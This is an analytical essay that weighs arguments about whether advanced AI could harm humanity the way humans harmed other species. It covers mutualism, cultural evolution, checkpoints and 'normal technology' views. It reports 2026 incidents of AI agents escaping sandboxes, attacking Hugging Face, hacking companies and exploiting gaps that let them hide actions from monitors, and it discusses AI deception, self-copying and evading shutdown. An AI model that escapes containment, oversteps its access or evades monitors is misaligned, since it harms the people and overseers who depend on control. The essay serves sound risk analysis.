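The most interesting example in their essay partly weakens their argument. To show that intelligence doesn't decide which species survive, they describe how plants spread rapidly in the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, and changed the atmosphere. Scientists believe this helped to cause a mass extinction in which three-quarters of all species died out, many of them probably more intelligent than plants. This is good reason to doubt that the most intelligent species always wins. But it also shows that a newcomer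 can do great damage merely by growing, without hunting other species or wishing to dominate them.

Their list also leaves out the harm that newcomers can do through others. Rats that came ashore from ships have wiped out island birds that the sailors never touched. An AI system could similarly do its worst damage through someone else, such as a person it helps to make a weapon.

### How long dependence lasts

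Richards and colleagues also argue that a superintelligence would protect people because it would depend on them. It would presumably understand that it needs humans to keep it running, as humans need plants for oxygen. They think this makes mutualism, a relationship that benefits both sides, far more likely than competition. Nature has many examples. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves wander among them, and the wolves mostly leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because rodents are easier to catch near the herd. Humans could wipe out honeybees but need them to pollinate crops.

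But dependence can end. People bred horses in enormous numbers while they needed them for ploughing and transport, and kept far fewer once they had engines. Richards and colleagues accept that if machines ran the mines, shipping, power plants, chip factories and all the logistics between them, a superintelligent AI might decide that humans were superfluous or a drain on resources. They expect this degree of automation to take a long time, because robotics advances much more slowly than software, and they expect people to have a chance to intervene at each step.

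Even while a stronger party depends on a weaker one, that protects only what the stronger party needs. Humans depend on chickens and keep billions of them, many in cages. Butterick similarly fears that an AI might turn people into "domesticated animals grazing in its pasture". He thinks the simplest way for an AI to keep the power grid running would be to use people as instruments, since they are plentiful and easy to manipulate. An AI could also need engineers to maintain its chips without needing everyone else.

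People are also coming to depend on AI, which the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists among the early signs that humans and AI could evolve into a single unit. This dependence could give both sides a reason to cooperate, but it would also make a harmful system harder to switch off, because people would lose something they rely on.

If an AI system treats people well only because it needs them, its good record is little evidence of how it will act when it no longer does. Butterick expects a successful AI of the kind he fears to show no symptoms for a long time, because it relies on people and symptoms would provoke them to resist. Mutualism may therefore explain why early harms are small or absent, but it gives no reason to expect the same of later harms.

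Some species coexist without needing each other. Humans could try to exterminate jellyfish, but it's easier to leave the water when they appear. Greater capability can make it easier both to fight and to avoid fighting, so we can't predict which a more capable newcomer will choose from its power alone. Avoidance works with jellyfish partly because few people want the places where they live. People do want the land where rainforests grow, and clearing it has harmed the animals there.

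### What current models seem to pursue

In one version of Bostrom's paperclip example, a machine has to make exactly a million paperclips and then turns the solar system into equipment for checking its count. *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (AI Frontiers, 2025), co-written by the law professor Peter Salib, says that the large language models behind chatbots, which learn by imitating human text, don't behave like this. According to the classic argument, better reasoning would bring a stronger tendency to maximise. Models have become excellent reasoners, yet it's hard to imagine one counting the same pile of paperclips forever.

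The essay also warns that if models are humanlike because they imitate humans, newer training methods that reward results could make them less so. Reasoning models begin as ordinary language models, then go through a second phase of training that rewards long chains of reasoning for reaching correct answers in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result. AlphaZero learned to play board games in a similar way, and its strategies can be incomprehensible to people. Even a humanlike AI might be dangerous, since humans fight over scarce resources and AI systems may come to compete with humans for them.

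In his 2026 essay *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry goes further and says that the word "goal" covers two very different things. An animal's goals are drives that it carries everywhere, tied to a sense of self and an impulse to stay alive. A digital system's goals are narrow targets that depend on the context, and it does nothing without a request. He quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who observes that one AI "system" may consist of dozens of models that start up for a brief task, with no lasting entity behind them. Boudry also denies that these systems deceive anyone in the biological sense. A moth's mimicry helps its genes spread, even though the moth doesn't intend to fool anyone, whereas a language model in use gains nothing comparable from a lie.

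Readers objected in the comments that AI agents now pursue goals over increasingly long periods. They cited the OpenAI agents that had recently escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face. An agent in the middle of a long task is certainly doing more than waiting for a question.

The early-harm argument also requires only that a system's behaviour tends towards some outcome, which is a weaker claim than the one Boudry denies. The system need not have a self or stand to gain. If a model misleads people whenever that helps it finish a task, they can expect it to do so again. Boudry's point about short-lived tasks has more force against the prediction that the harm will grow. A thousand brief runs of the same model may repeat the same small harm without any run building on the last. For the harm to grow, the runs would have to get longer, pass their work on to one another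 or gain access to more important systems.

The AI Frontiers essay and Boudry's essay both argue from how people build these models and how the models behave in ordinary use. Neither reports an experiment on how persistently a model pursues a goal, so they can show that the paperclip maximizer is a poor description of these models, but not which description would be better.

### Humans who serve ants

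Suppose developers could instil any goals they liked. The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* (2026), argues that they still might not know which goals to choose. He imagines that ants have somehow managed to make humans serve them, by the ants' own ideas of what matters. Seven short memoirs by these humans describe how it might go:

1. Humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters. They never study disease, so when one strikes the colonies, they can't help.
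2. Humans get their satisfaction from killing anteaters near a colony. They therefore farm anteaters, release them beside the ants and kill them, sometimes too late.
3. Humans may study the world in their spare time and identify a deadly fungus, but the help they give the ants stays much the same.
4. Humans may only pass on information. They can't explain infection to an ant.
5. Humans may take only actions that ants would recognise, such as leading a sick ant away. An antifungal drug is off limits.
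6. Humans may do anything except alter the ant hill. They fill other planets with laboratories for protecting the ants, who know nothing about it and can never leave Earth.
7. A human council tries to work out what ants would want if they understood physics. It accelerates some ants to nearly the speed of light.

Conitzer finds none of these completely satisfactory. Humans who do only what ants can understand are of little use in an emergency, but if they're allowed to do more, the ants can't check what they're doing. He suspects that people would be in the ants' position with a superintelligence, whose options might not fit human concepts at all.

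Conitzer grants that the comparison is "very much broken" in one respect, because ants and humans both evolved while people make AI. This doesn't undermine his argument, because he assumes that the ants have already succeeded in shaping human goals and asks only what success would look like. A more serious difference is that people, unlike ants, can ask questions and learn. Conitzer considers whether people could keep up this way with help from AI, but he sees no reason to be confident that they can understand everything important.

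The memoirs give mixed support to the early-harm argument. In four of the seven, disease kills the ants and the humans merely fail to prevent it. In the sixth, the ants are safer than any ants have ever been. Humans make things worse than if they had never come only in the second, and there the early signs are misleading. An ant would see a human leap out and kill an anteater but could not know that the same human had put it there, so natives who watched only for small harms might count the killing as a favour.

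### Whether such arguments persuade anyone

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, found that they split along similar lines, with one group seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other seeing it as an uncontrollable agent.

In AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), Katja Grace and Nathan Young tested how arguments affected estimates of AI risk among members of the American public. They ran four polls with about 570 people, 500 of them in the main poll. Each participant estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause humanity's extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and then gave a second estimate. Ten of the arguments were real, including the second species argument. The eleventh was a control, which said only that AI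 might contribute a lot to music production.

In the first poll, each argument came with counterarguments underneath. Afterwards 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged. If the 28 who changed their estimates had been equally likely to go either way, a split this uneven would occur about one time in eighty. Grace and Young then removed the counterarguments, and estimates rose overall. In the main poll, which had none, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% gave the same answer, and the average rose by about 1.3%. Roughly 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them, a gap that chance alone would produce about one time in fourteen.

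The second species argument ranked in the middle for how much it changed people's estimates. People changed their estimates more after reading about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, for example through dangerous new tools or events that unfold too fast. Only two arguments were rated more compelling than the control, which was about music, and two of the real arguments raised people's estimates less than the control did.

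Some of the change in estimates was probably noise. People who answered with a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, perhaps because it's hard to hit the same number twice. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut an estimate from 26% to zero. Grace called the polls small and scrappy and said nobody had checked them carefully for errors.

The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. Participants read that experts give human extinction a substantial probability, with 5% as the example, but their own initial estimates had an average of 24% and a median of 11%. One reader suggested that participants had moved towards the lower number. Another pointed out that the counterarguments always came last in the first poll, and proposed printing a reply after each one to see whether the effect would reverse again.

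## The objection that intelligence alone did not make humans dominant

An AI system whose goals conflicted with human ones would still need the means to pursue its goals. The gorilla comparison shows that humans had the means, but not which human ability supplied them. If it was individual intelligence, a more intelligent machine should have the means too. If it was language, large population or hands, the comparison applies to AI only if AI has these or a substitute.

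This matters for the third premise of the early-harm argument, that the newcomer will become able to do more. Getting better at a task does not guarantee this, since a chess program could improve for fifty years without becoming able to hurt anyone.

### Elephants, moths and calculators

If intelligence generally led to dominance, clever animals would dominate less clever ones throughout nature. AI Impacts offers elephants as a counterexample, since they are much more intelligent than moths but haven't clearly dominated them in any sense. Carlsmith's example of chimpanzees, which never controlled mice, is another.

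Someone who credits intelligence can reply that it leads to dominance only above a threshold, just as a plane leaves the ground only above a certain speed, and that elephants may be below that threshold. But humans are the only living species to have crossed the supposed threshold, so we can't learn from other animals where it lies or whether intelligence is what got humans past it.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, doubts that general intelligence benefits the species that has it. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and clever species haven't fared better than others in mass extinctions. He suspects people rate intelligence highly because they measure success by things like technology, which intelligent species are good at. He may be right about survival, but the early-harm argument is about what a newcomer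 does to others while it exists, and Klotz accepts that humans are ecologically dominant.

His example of cyanobacteria is more relevant. These microbes put oxygen into the Earth's atmosphere without anything like general intelligence, much as the plants of the Late Devonian changed the air and helped to cause a mass extinction. Both did it by reproducing, using sunlight, water and other common materials. A program can also copy itself, but only onto existing computers, so to spread as plants did, it would need something to build more of them.

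AI Impacts also objects that "cognitive abilities" is a very broad notion. A calculator is better than every human at sums, but that doesn't let it dominate anyone. A machine would have to be better at the abilities that bring power, and Carlsmith's report suggests some: scientific research, engineering, persuasion, and business, military and political strategy. These are more plausible sources of power than arithmetic. But people rarely do any of them alone, so the power may belong to groups.

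### What small children can do that apes can't

A human brain is about three times as large as a great ape's. One hypothesis is that the extra tissue improves every kind of thinking, including memory, learning speed and long-range planning. Another, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, is that humans have a special talent for learning from other people and acquire most of their other abilities that way.

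Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested the two hypotheses against each other. They gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The apes lived in sanctuaries and a care centre in Africa and Indonesia. The children had been talking for about a year but were several years away from school and reading, so they had had little time to learn from their culture. If humans are simply cleverer, the children should have beaten the apes by a similar margin on every test.

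Each participant spent three to five hours on the tests. The physical tests covered space, quantities and causes. For example, participants had to follow a hidden reward as it moved or tell which of two amounts was larger. The social tests covered communication, learning by watching, and working out what someone else was looking at or trying to do.

| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
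|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after watching someone else solve it | 86% | 10% | 7% |

The children were no better than the chimpanzees at physical tasks overall, and were much worse at using the stick. But they got about twice as many of the social tasks right, and the largest gap was in learning from a demonstration.

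The results fit the cultural hypothesis well and don't fit the idea that humans have more of every mental ability from the start. Herrmann and colleagues mention another possibility, that the human speciality might be understanding hidden causes, including other people's intentions. The children also beat the apes at some physical tasks that required judging causes, such as choosing the cup that rattled. Humans designed and ran the tests, which may have put the apes at a disadvantage, although earlier studies with the same social tasks found no sign that apes did better with a partner of their own species.

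The experiment measured skills rather than power, which two-year-olds don't have. Social skill isn't enough for dominance either. Herrmann and colleagues note that dogs do worse than chimpanzees on physical tasks but better on social ones. Humans still control how dogs live. If the cultural hypothesis is right, learning from others matters because of what it lets a population build up over many generations.

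### One clever individual among many

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich is one of the best-known defenders of this account of human success. People copy what their elders do, occasionally improve it, and pass it on. After enough generations, a community has tools and customs that none of its members could have invented alone.

A clever adult from a warm city, left alone on an Arctic coast in autumn with no equipment, would have to invent winter clothing, a shelter and a way to catch seals before the cold killed him. People have lived on such coasts for thousands of years, but they learned these skills from others. Carlsmith, citing Henrich, thinks that a single human without help or education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

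Some evolutionary psychologists give more credit to individual intelligence. They think humans evolved a flexible intelligence that lets them improvise in almost any environment, and that learning from one another adds to it. The two accounts overlap, since a culture can't improve unless some of its members have good ideas. They differ over how much a clever individual could achieve without the culture.

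The timing of human success favours culture over individual intelligence as the explanation. Klotz puts the age of *Homo sapiens* at roughly 300,000 years, but clear signs of symbolic thought and complex toolmaking appear only around 77,000 years ago. The population has since grown from perhaps a few hundred thousand to over eight billion, and individual brains surely didn't improve by anything like the same factor.

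This objection supports the early-harm argument in one way, though it may seem to weaken it. Suppose an observer had tested the memory and reasoning of individual humans every thousand years. The scores might hardly have changed, even as the harm humans could do to other species grew enormously. A group of newcomers can therefore become more capable without any member becoming more intelligent. Natives looking for an early warning would have done better to watch whether the newcomers' tools kept improving from one generation to the next.

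The cultural account gives less reason to worry about a single newcomer. Suppose a modern engineer finds herself in the Stone Age, where only she knows that steel, rifles and antibiotics are possible. She would still probably not take over. She doesn't speak the language, has never made steel without a steelworks, and needs food right away. The people around her outnumber her, know which plants are poisonous, and could attack her while she sleeps.

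A single superintelligent program among eight billion people might be in a similar position. It would be more intelligent, but they would have the institutions, the equipment and the numbers. An important difference is that the engineer's knowledge is nearly useless because the Stone Age has no industry to apply it to. An AI system would arrive in a world full of factories and laboratories, able to speak the local languages and pay people for their help.

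### Copies that work together

Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* describes a path to superintelligence that involves many AIs. Once people had built an AI, they could copy it, and the copies could cooperate, learn from one another as members of a culture do, and help improve the training of their successors.

The engineer's prospects would be much better if she could copy herself, as a program can. A thousand copies could stand guard in shifts, look for ore, learn the language and tell the others what they found. Training another human engineer takes decades, but another copy of a program needs only a computer to run on.

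AI systems could also be fast. Carlsmith repeats Bostrom's comparison of neurons, which fire at most hundreds of times a second, with computer chips, which can run at about two billion cycles a second. The chips are roughly ten million times faster, but one step of a chip does much less than a brain does between one firing and the next, so an AI wouldn't necessarily think ten million times faster. Even so, a fast system could fit many rounds of trial and error into the time people need for one meeting.

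In response to the cultural objection, Carlsmith accepts that the most powerful human actors have been groups with technology, such as countries and companies, but he replies that non-human agents can form groups and build technology too. Human organisations are also limited by what humans can do and guided by human values, while a company made up entirely of AIs need not be. He concedes that the warning about building more intelligent agents might mislead if it ignores the difference between individuals and groups, or between intelligence and technology. He thinks a full version of the warning may require AI that automates human thinking more completely than his report assumes.

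Culture may even be easier for AI to acquire than it was for humans. People have already written down much of what they know, and language models learn from those texts, so they don't have to rediscover it all from scratch. But a culture improves because some of its members try things that the others wouldn't have, so a thousand copies of one model aren't as useful as a thousand different people if the copies all miss the same thing.

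A group of AI systems could also be better than humans at the right things without any one system being better at all of them. In a discussion of *The bullseye framework*, an essay against AI doom, one participant argues that taking control over humans and running a multinational company need many of the same abilities, including engineering, researching new technologies and managing large organisations. Another replies that an agent would have to be close to the best at all of them to conquer the world, and that this is very unlikely because no human comes close. Humans, however, overpowered other species without any one person excelling at everything, because good trackers worked with good spear makers. AI systems could divide the work in the same way.

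There is now some evidence that many AI agents can work together. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk recounts that the agents that escaped their test environment in the Hugging Face incident coordinated in real time. They were searching the internet for solutions to the test problems and hints on how to do well.

Mounk raises this coordination with Kaplan, an AI entrepreneur who lectures at Stanford. Kaplan can't rule out that AI will wipe out humanity, but he considers it about as worrying as the chance that hostile aliens will land tomorrow. He may be right that extinction is very improbable, but the comparison with aliens doesn't help much with the narrower question of whether AI systems can act as a group, because there is now a case to study.

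The case supports only part of the cultural account. The agents coordinated, which isolated geniuses couldn't have done. But human culture became powerful because knowledge outlived the people who discovered it. A single incident can't show whether groups of agents would keep improving on one another's work for years.

### Energy, materials and hands

A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which a person can supply by catching fish and picking berries. Even a large, well-coordinated group of AI agents would depend on people for chips and electricity.

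Francis Fukuyama, a political scientist at Stanford, argues in Persuasion's *What AI Hypists Miss* that AI enthusiasts greatly overestimate what intelligence can do by itself. He has spent a decade teaching cases about cities such as Hyderabad and Dhaka, which struggle to provide clean water because of obstacles that a more intelligent plan wouldn't remove. Engineers know what an efficient water system looks like, and development banks have offered money. But residents don't trust their governments to spend it well, businesses don't want the streets dug up, and armed "water mafias" protect their trade in overpriced water.

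Fukuyama's other main example is his furnace. The new one didn't fit through the attic door, so the contractor sawed a larger opening, brought the furnace in, repaired the frame, and routed the ducts and wiring to suit the shape of the house. Fukuyama says no robot could have done this, and he finds it hard to imagine one doing it soon. Robots are common in factories and on farms, but most are programmed for a narrow set of tasks. He suspects the same was true of the Chinese humanoid robots that recently impressed people with their kung fu. His colleague Alex Stamos, a security expert, says "my dog knows more physics than an LLM", meaning that a language model can recite Newton's laws but couldn't direct a robot to chase a frisbee as the dog does.

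These are one observer's judgements, not backed by measurements of how fast robots are improving. But if he's right, AI gains less from written culture than it seems to. A contractor knows things about old door frames that nobody has written down, and much of the knowledge that keeps a mine or a chip factory running may also be unwritten.

Fukuyama also doubts that AI could make the economy grow by 10% a year. At that rate, output doubles in about seven years, and he says the planet can't supply enough water, land, minerals, energy or people for that, however intelligent the machines become.

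Such limits do more to prevent building than to prevent harm. Thousands of people must cooperate to give Dhaka clean water, but a small armed gang can stop them. Humans killed many animals before they had factories, and without doubling their output every seven years. Fukuyama's examples are therefore good evidence against a sudden AI utopia, but weaker evidence against serious damage, especially to the computer systems that AI agents can reach without a body.

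In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) reports a September 2026 warning by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. Even if this forecast came true, the AI would still depend on people to repair the cables, although those people get many of their instructions and their pay through the internet. Franzen is more worried that people will use AI to oppress and kill other people.

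Fukuyama has since moved closer to those who worry about AI, publishing another essay in Persuasion on 21 September, *Why I Changed My Mind About AI Risk*. In *Pensar la IA*, Nubiola quotes its main claim that the chief danger comes from the growing use of ever more capable AI agents rather than from superintelligence. People already ask agents to manage their email, draw up business strategies and select military targets. Fukuyama points out that every hierarchy, from a company to a national government, depends on delegating decisions.

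An AI system can get around many of the physical limits by delegating to people. One that selects targets doesn't need a robot arm, because soldiers will fire the weapons. One that manages a building firm doesn't need to know how to fit a furnace through an attic door, because it can send a contractor. Early humans couldn't have got gorillas to clear their own forest, but an AI system could have people do physical work for it for as long as they followed its instructions.

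For AI, then, the third premise can come true in a way that has no parallel among gorillas. Suppose an agent that handles one person's email deletes some important messages to tidy the inbox, and the next day a company gives the same agent control of its payroll. The agent is no more intelligent than before, but the same carelessness could now leave thousands of people unpaid.

People can also take such access away. Nubiola recalls the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* in which an astronaut pulls out the computer HAL's memory cards, and he thinks people will always be able to unplug their machines. HAL was one computer on one ship, and the astronaut already knew that it had turned against the crew. Unplugging an AI would be harder if copies ran on many companies' computers.

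## The view that small harms lead people to correct the danger

When a machine hurts someone, people can unplug it, work out why it happened, and build the next machine differently. An early harm may make a larger one less likely, because it gives people a reason to act and a clue about what to change.

Aviation is the usual example. In January 1954 a Comet, the first jet airliner in commercial service, broke up over the Mediterranean. Engineers made many changes to the other Comets, which returned to service in March, but a second one broke up in April. Investigators then put a Comet's cabin in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside, as a series of flights would, until the metal split. The cause was fatigue, in which small cracks grow each time the metal stretches. Manufacturers designed later airliners to withstand it, and flying became far safer even as aircraft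 got larger and the number of flights grew.

A small early harm can suggest that a new agent is dangerous and still make great harm less likely. Suppose an AI system that has done no harm so far has a 10% chance of hiding a dangerous fault. Nobody is very worried, so people find and fix such faults only one time in five, which leaves an 8% chance of great harm later. If the system then does a small harm, the chance that it has the fault rises to 30%, but people are alarmed and fix it nine times in ten, so the chance of great harm falls to 3%. If they fixed it only half the time, the chance would rise to 15%. With these made-up figures, the small harm leaves people safer only if they then fix the fault at least about three times in four.

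Gorillas couldn't do any of this, and the protection they have now comes from other humans. The early-harm argument assumes that nobody steps in between the small harm and the large one. That assumption was therefore true of gorillas and humans, but it may be false of humans and AI.

### Checkpoints

Richards and colleagues use "checkpoints" to mean the points at which people could step in, and expect these to show when a hypothetical danger has become pressing. They compare the fear of rogue AI to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad, however unlikely. But they expect people to know in advance if extinction by AI is becoming a credible threat, whereas no one gets advance warning of hell. Until then, they would rather people worked on present harms, such as surveillance and disinformation.

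An obvious objection is that a superintelligence could manipulate people into allowing it to proceed. Richards and colleagues answer that manipulation is already a problem, and that people should fight it as they fight phishing, with training and software. The advice is sensible, but it assumes that defences built against today's manipulation would work against a much more capable manipulator.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, combine this essay with similar remarks by others. Steven Pinker, for instance, wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer is "don't build one". In 2016 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, asked whether humans wouldn't notice an AI causing their extinction and turn the computers off, though he has since warned of existential risk himself, mainly from misuse. Swoboda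 and colleagues reconstruct the argument roughly like this:

1. A superintelligence could threaten humanity only after passing several checkpoints.
2. At these checkpoints, people decide whether to build it, give up control of the resources it needs, automate the whole economy, give it access to weapons of mass destruction, and shut it down if it becomes a threat.
3. At every checkpoint, people have an opportunity to intervene.
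4. So people can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

Each added checkpoint probably reduces the danger less than it would if the decisions were independent. A company that lets a dangerous system through the first checkpoint because a rival is close behind will often have the same reason at the second. If people stopped the system half the time at each of five checkpoints, and each decision were independent of the others, it would get past all five about 3% of the time. If one cause settled all five decisions, it would get through half the time, as if there were only one checkpoint.

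Swoboda and colleagues object instead that four of the five checkpoints come too late, after someone has built the superintelligence. Such a system could make money on financial markets, win people over through social media, or hack into a weapons facility. It could also copy itself elsewhere before anyone tried to shut it down. All this follows fairly easily from the definition of a superintelligence. It is much less clear that a weaker system could do the same, and the first harms will come from weaker systems.

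Swoboda and colleagues find the remaining checkpoint, whether to build the system at all, more promising. To use it, though, people would have to recognise that a system was dangerous before it was built, and then agree to stop everyone from building it. Developers have often failed to predict what a new model could do, and the tools for examining a model's inner workings can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Competition also gives companies a reason to play down the danger. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a six-month pause, and Swoboda and colleagues point out that no leading laboratory took part. They reason that companies that wouldn't pause when little money was at stake are unlikely to act responsibly when far more is.

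### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives a fuller account of why people would have time to correct mistakes. They expect AI to change the world over decades, much as electricity and the internet did. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, customers have to adopt it, and organisations have to rearrange their work around it. All this is slower where mistakes can kill, as in hospitals.

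Narayanan and Kapoor use this view to answer the paperclip story. They imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, people would shut it down and redesign it long before they trusted it with anything important. A system has to do well at minor tasks before it gets major ones, so on their account it would be tested repeatedly before it gained power. They also think people can control a system without getting its goals exactly right, by limiting its permissions, monitoring it and building in fail-safes, as engineers do with other machines.

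People who hold this view cite self-driving cars as an industry where safety and commercial success went together. In October 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. Cruise handled the accident badly, and it did more to end the company's robotaxi business than years of warnings had. California suspended Cruise's permit, and a little over a year later General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis.

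The robot that steals paperclips is easy to catch because it behaves as badly in a small task as it would in a large one. A robot that understood the consequences it would face for stealing might pay for the paperclips until it controlled the shop. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that deception is possible, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can work on, like other faults.

Slow adoption also protects only against systems that can't do harm until people adopt them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still in testing, so hospitals and banks could not have prevented the attack by being slow to buy them.

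### What people corrected in 2026

The evidence from the 2023 letter is now out of date, because two leading laboratories have since halted or delayed training. In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. In September another OpenAI model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and the company again paused training its most capable models.

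During the second pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their restricted environments. According to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws, tightened its network restrictions and resumed training on 1 October. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially use while evading its monitors.

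This is close to what the correction view predicts. After something went wrong, people stopped, searched for related weaknesses and repaired the ones they found. But the Comets also went back into service after many repairs, before anyone knew why the first one had broken up. Similarly, closing the escape routes identified in OpenAI's exercise doesn't change whatever made a model try to get out. In terms of the early-harm argument, the repairs reduced the newcomer's opportunities without changing what it wants, which may be enough as long as containment holds.

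It also matters who checks the repairs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review. Agents could have used one to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. After an air crash, by contrast, a public body investigates, and a regulator can ground the aircraft until it is satisfied.

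OpenAI's tests also revealed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data, that could let attackers run their own code on other people's systems. Brotli's developers had fixed the root cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but they hadn't released a new version, so the people who needed the fix went without it for months.

The clearest success for the correction view may be OpenAI's decision in late September not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, at some cost to itself, because the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later. OpenAI said that the new model's slides, documents and spreadsheets follow the user's directions more closely. A model can improve at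 that and still do things nobody authorised, so it remains unclear whether OpenAI fixed the fault.

Anthropic went further in one respect, because it acted without a specific incident. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Ortutay quotes him in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) as saying the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving the models' capabilities to work such as safety and monitoring, and that the company was moving more than 100 other employees. It also reports that Anthropic had fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and was training sensitive models on isolated computers. Smaller research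 projects continued during the delay, which Amodei said he would extend if security wasn't good enough by January.

AI may also speed up the repairs. In an August 2026 study by Anthropic, AI systems that do research themselves mitigated ten target failures. But someone has to recognise a failure before making it a target, and that can take a while. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that Google's Gemini hacked three companies in May and that Google disclosed this only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal.

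All these pauses were voluntary, which is the main reason to doubt that they will continue. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety commitments, and dropped its pledge to pause. It delayed training nine months later, but no pledge required it to. Amodei thinks voluntary measures aren't enough and wants a federal law that would let a regulator block models that are too dangerous. He doesn't want development to stop altogether, partly because he fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first. A company that reasons this way will slow down only as much as it thinks it can without falling behind its rivals.

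The United States government has so far preferred voluntary commitments to law. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes as a single page. They agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and make a committee of independent directors responsible for ensuring that problems are fixed. As written, these commitments resemble the layers of inspection in aviation, but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) finds no formal enforcement mechanism in the accord, which President Trump called "morally binding".

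The promises have since become somewhat more definite. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Existing law adds some pressure too. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies for unfair or deceptive practices, and a federal task force is considering whether liability laws can hold them responsible for wrongdoing.

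In 2026, people noticed early harms and acted on them faster than Swoboda and colleagues had reason to expect. There is less evidence that people found the underlying causes, and almost none that they would accept a long delay while a competitor kept going.

### Measures that only postpone the failure

Suppose everyone does respond to small harms by making AI safer. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that this could make things worse. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. When she is four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so giving it to her would turn a few broken bones into a death. They think safety measures for AI may work like the chalk:

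1. A safety failure is certain to happen.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power at which we should expect the first failure.
4. If we expect an action to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.
5. So we shouldn't take these safety measures.

They define a failure as something like an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. None of the 2026 incidents described here came close to that. They present the argument as a puzzle in which apparently sound reasoning leads to a very implausible conclusion. They don't apply it to every kind of safety. For example, a maintenance checklist doesn't obviously make aircraft more dangerous later. Even if checklists encouraged manufacturers to build larger aircraft, the benefits of mass air travel would outweigh the occasional worse crash.

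The argument depends heavily on its first premise. Suppose that without a certain safety measure, the first failure will kill 10,000 people. With the measure, there will be either no failure or a later one that kills a million. On average, the measure saves lives only if it prevents the failure more than 99% of the time. If the earlier failure would have killed 100,000, the measure would save lives on average if it prevented the failure more than 90% of the time. So the argument doesn't require certainty that a safety measure will only postpone a failure.

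Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to expect safety measures to fail. Every safety measure relies on fallible people and devices, such as regulators and off switches. Safety also gets harder to improve as it nears perfection, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, while doing damage doesn't require such precision. And if people used AI to keep AI safe, the balance between protection and danger would fluctuate. They compare this to Superman and Lex Luthor both growing stronger, where even one day with Luthor ahead could be disastrous.

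These are good reasons to doubt that safety will ever be perfect, but imperfect safety doesn't make failure certain. Cappelen and colleagues themselves say, in answer to another objection, that a superintelligence might ignore people much as people ignore ants. If so, the later failure might never happen.

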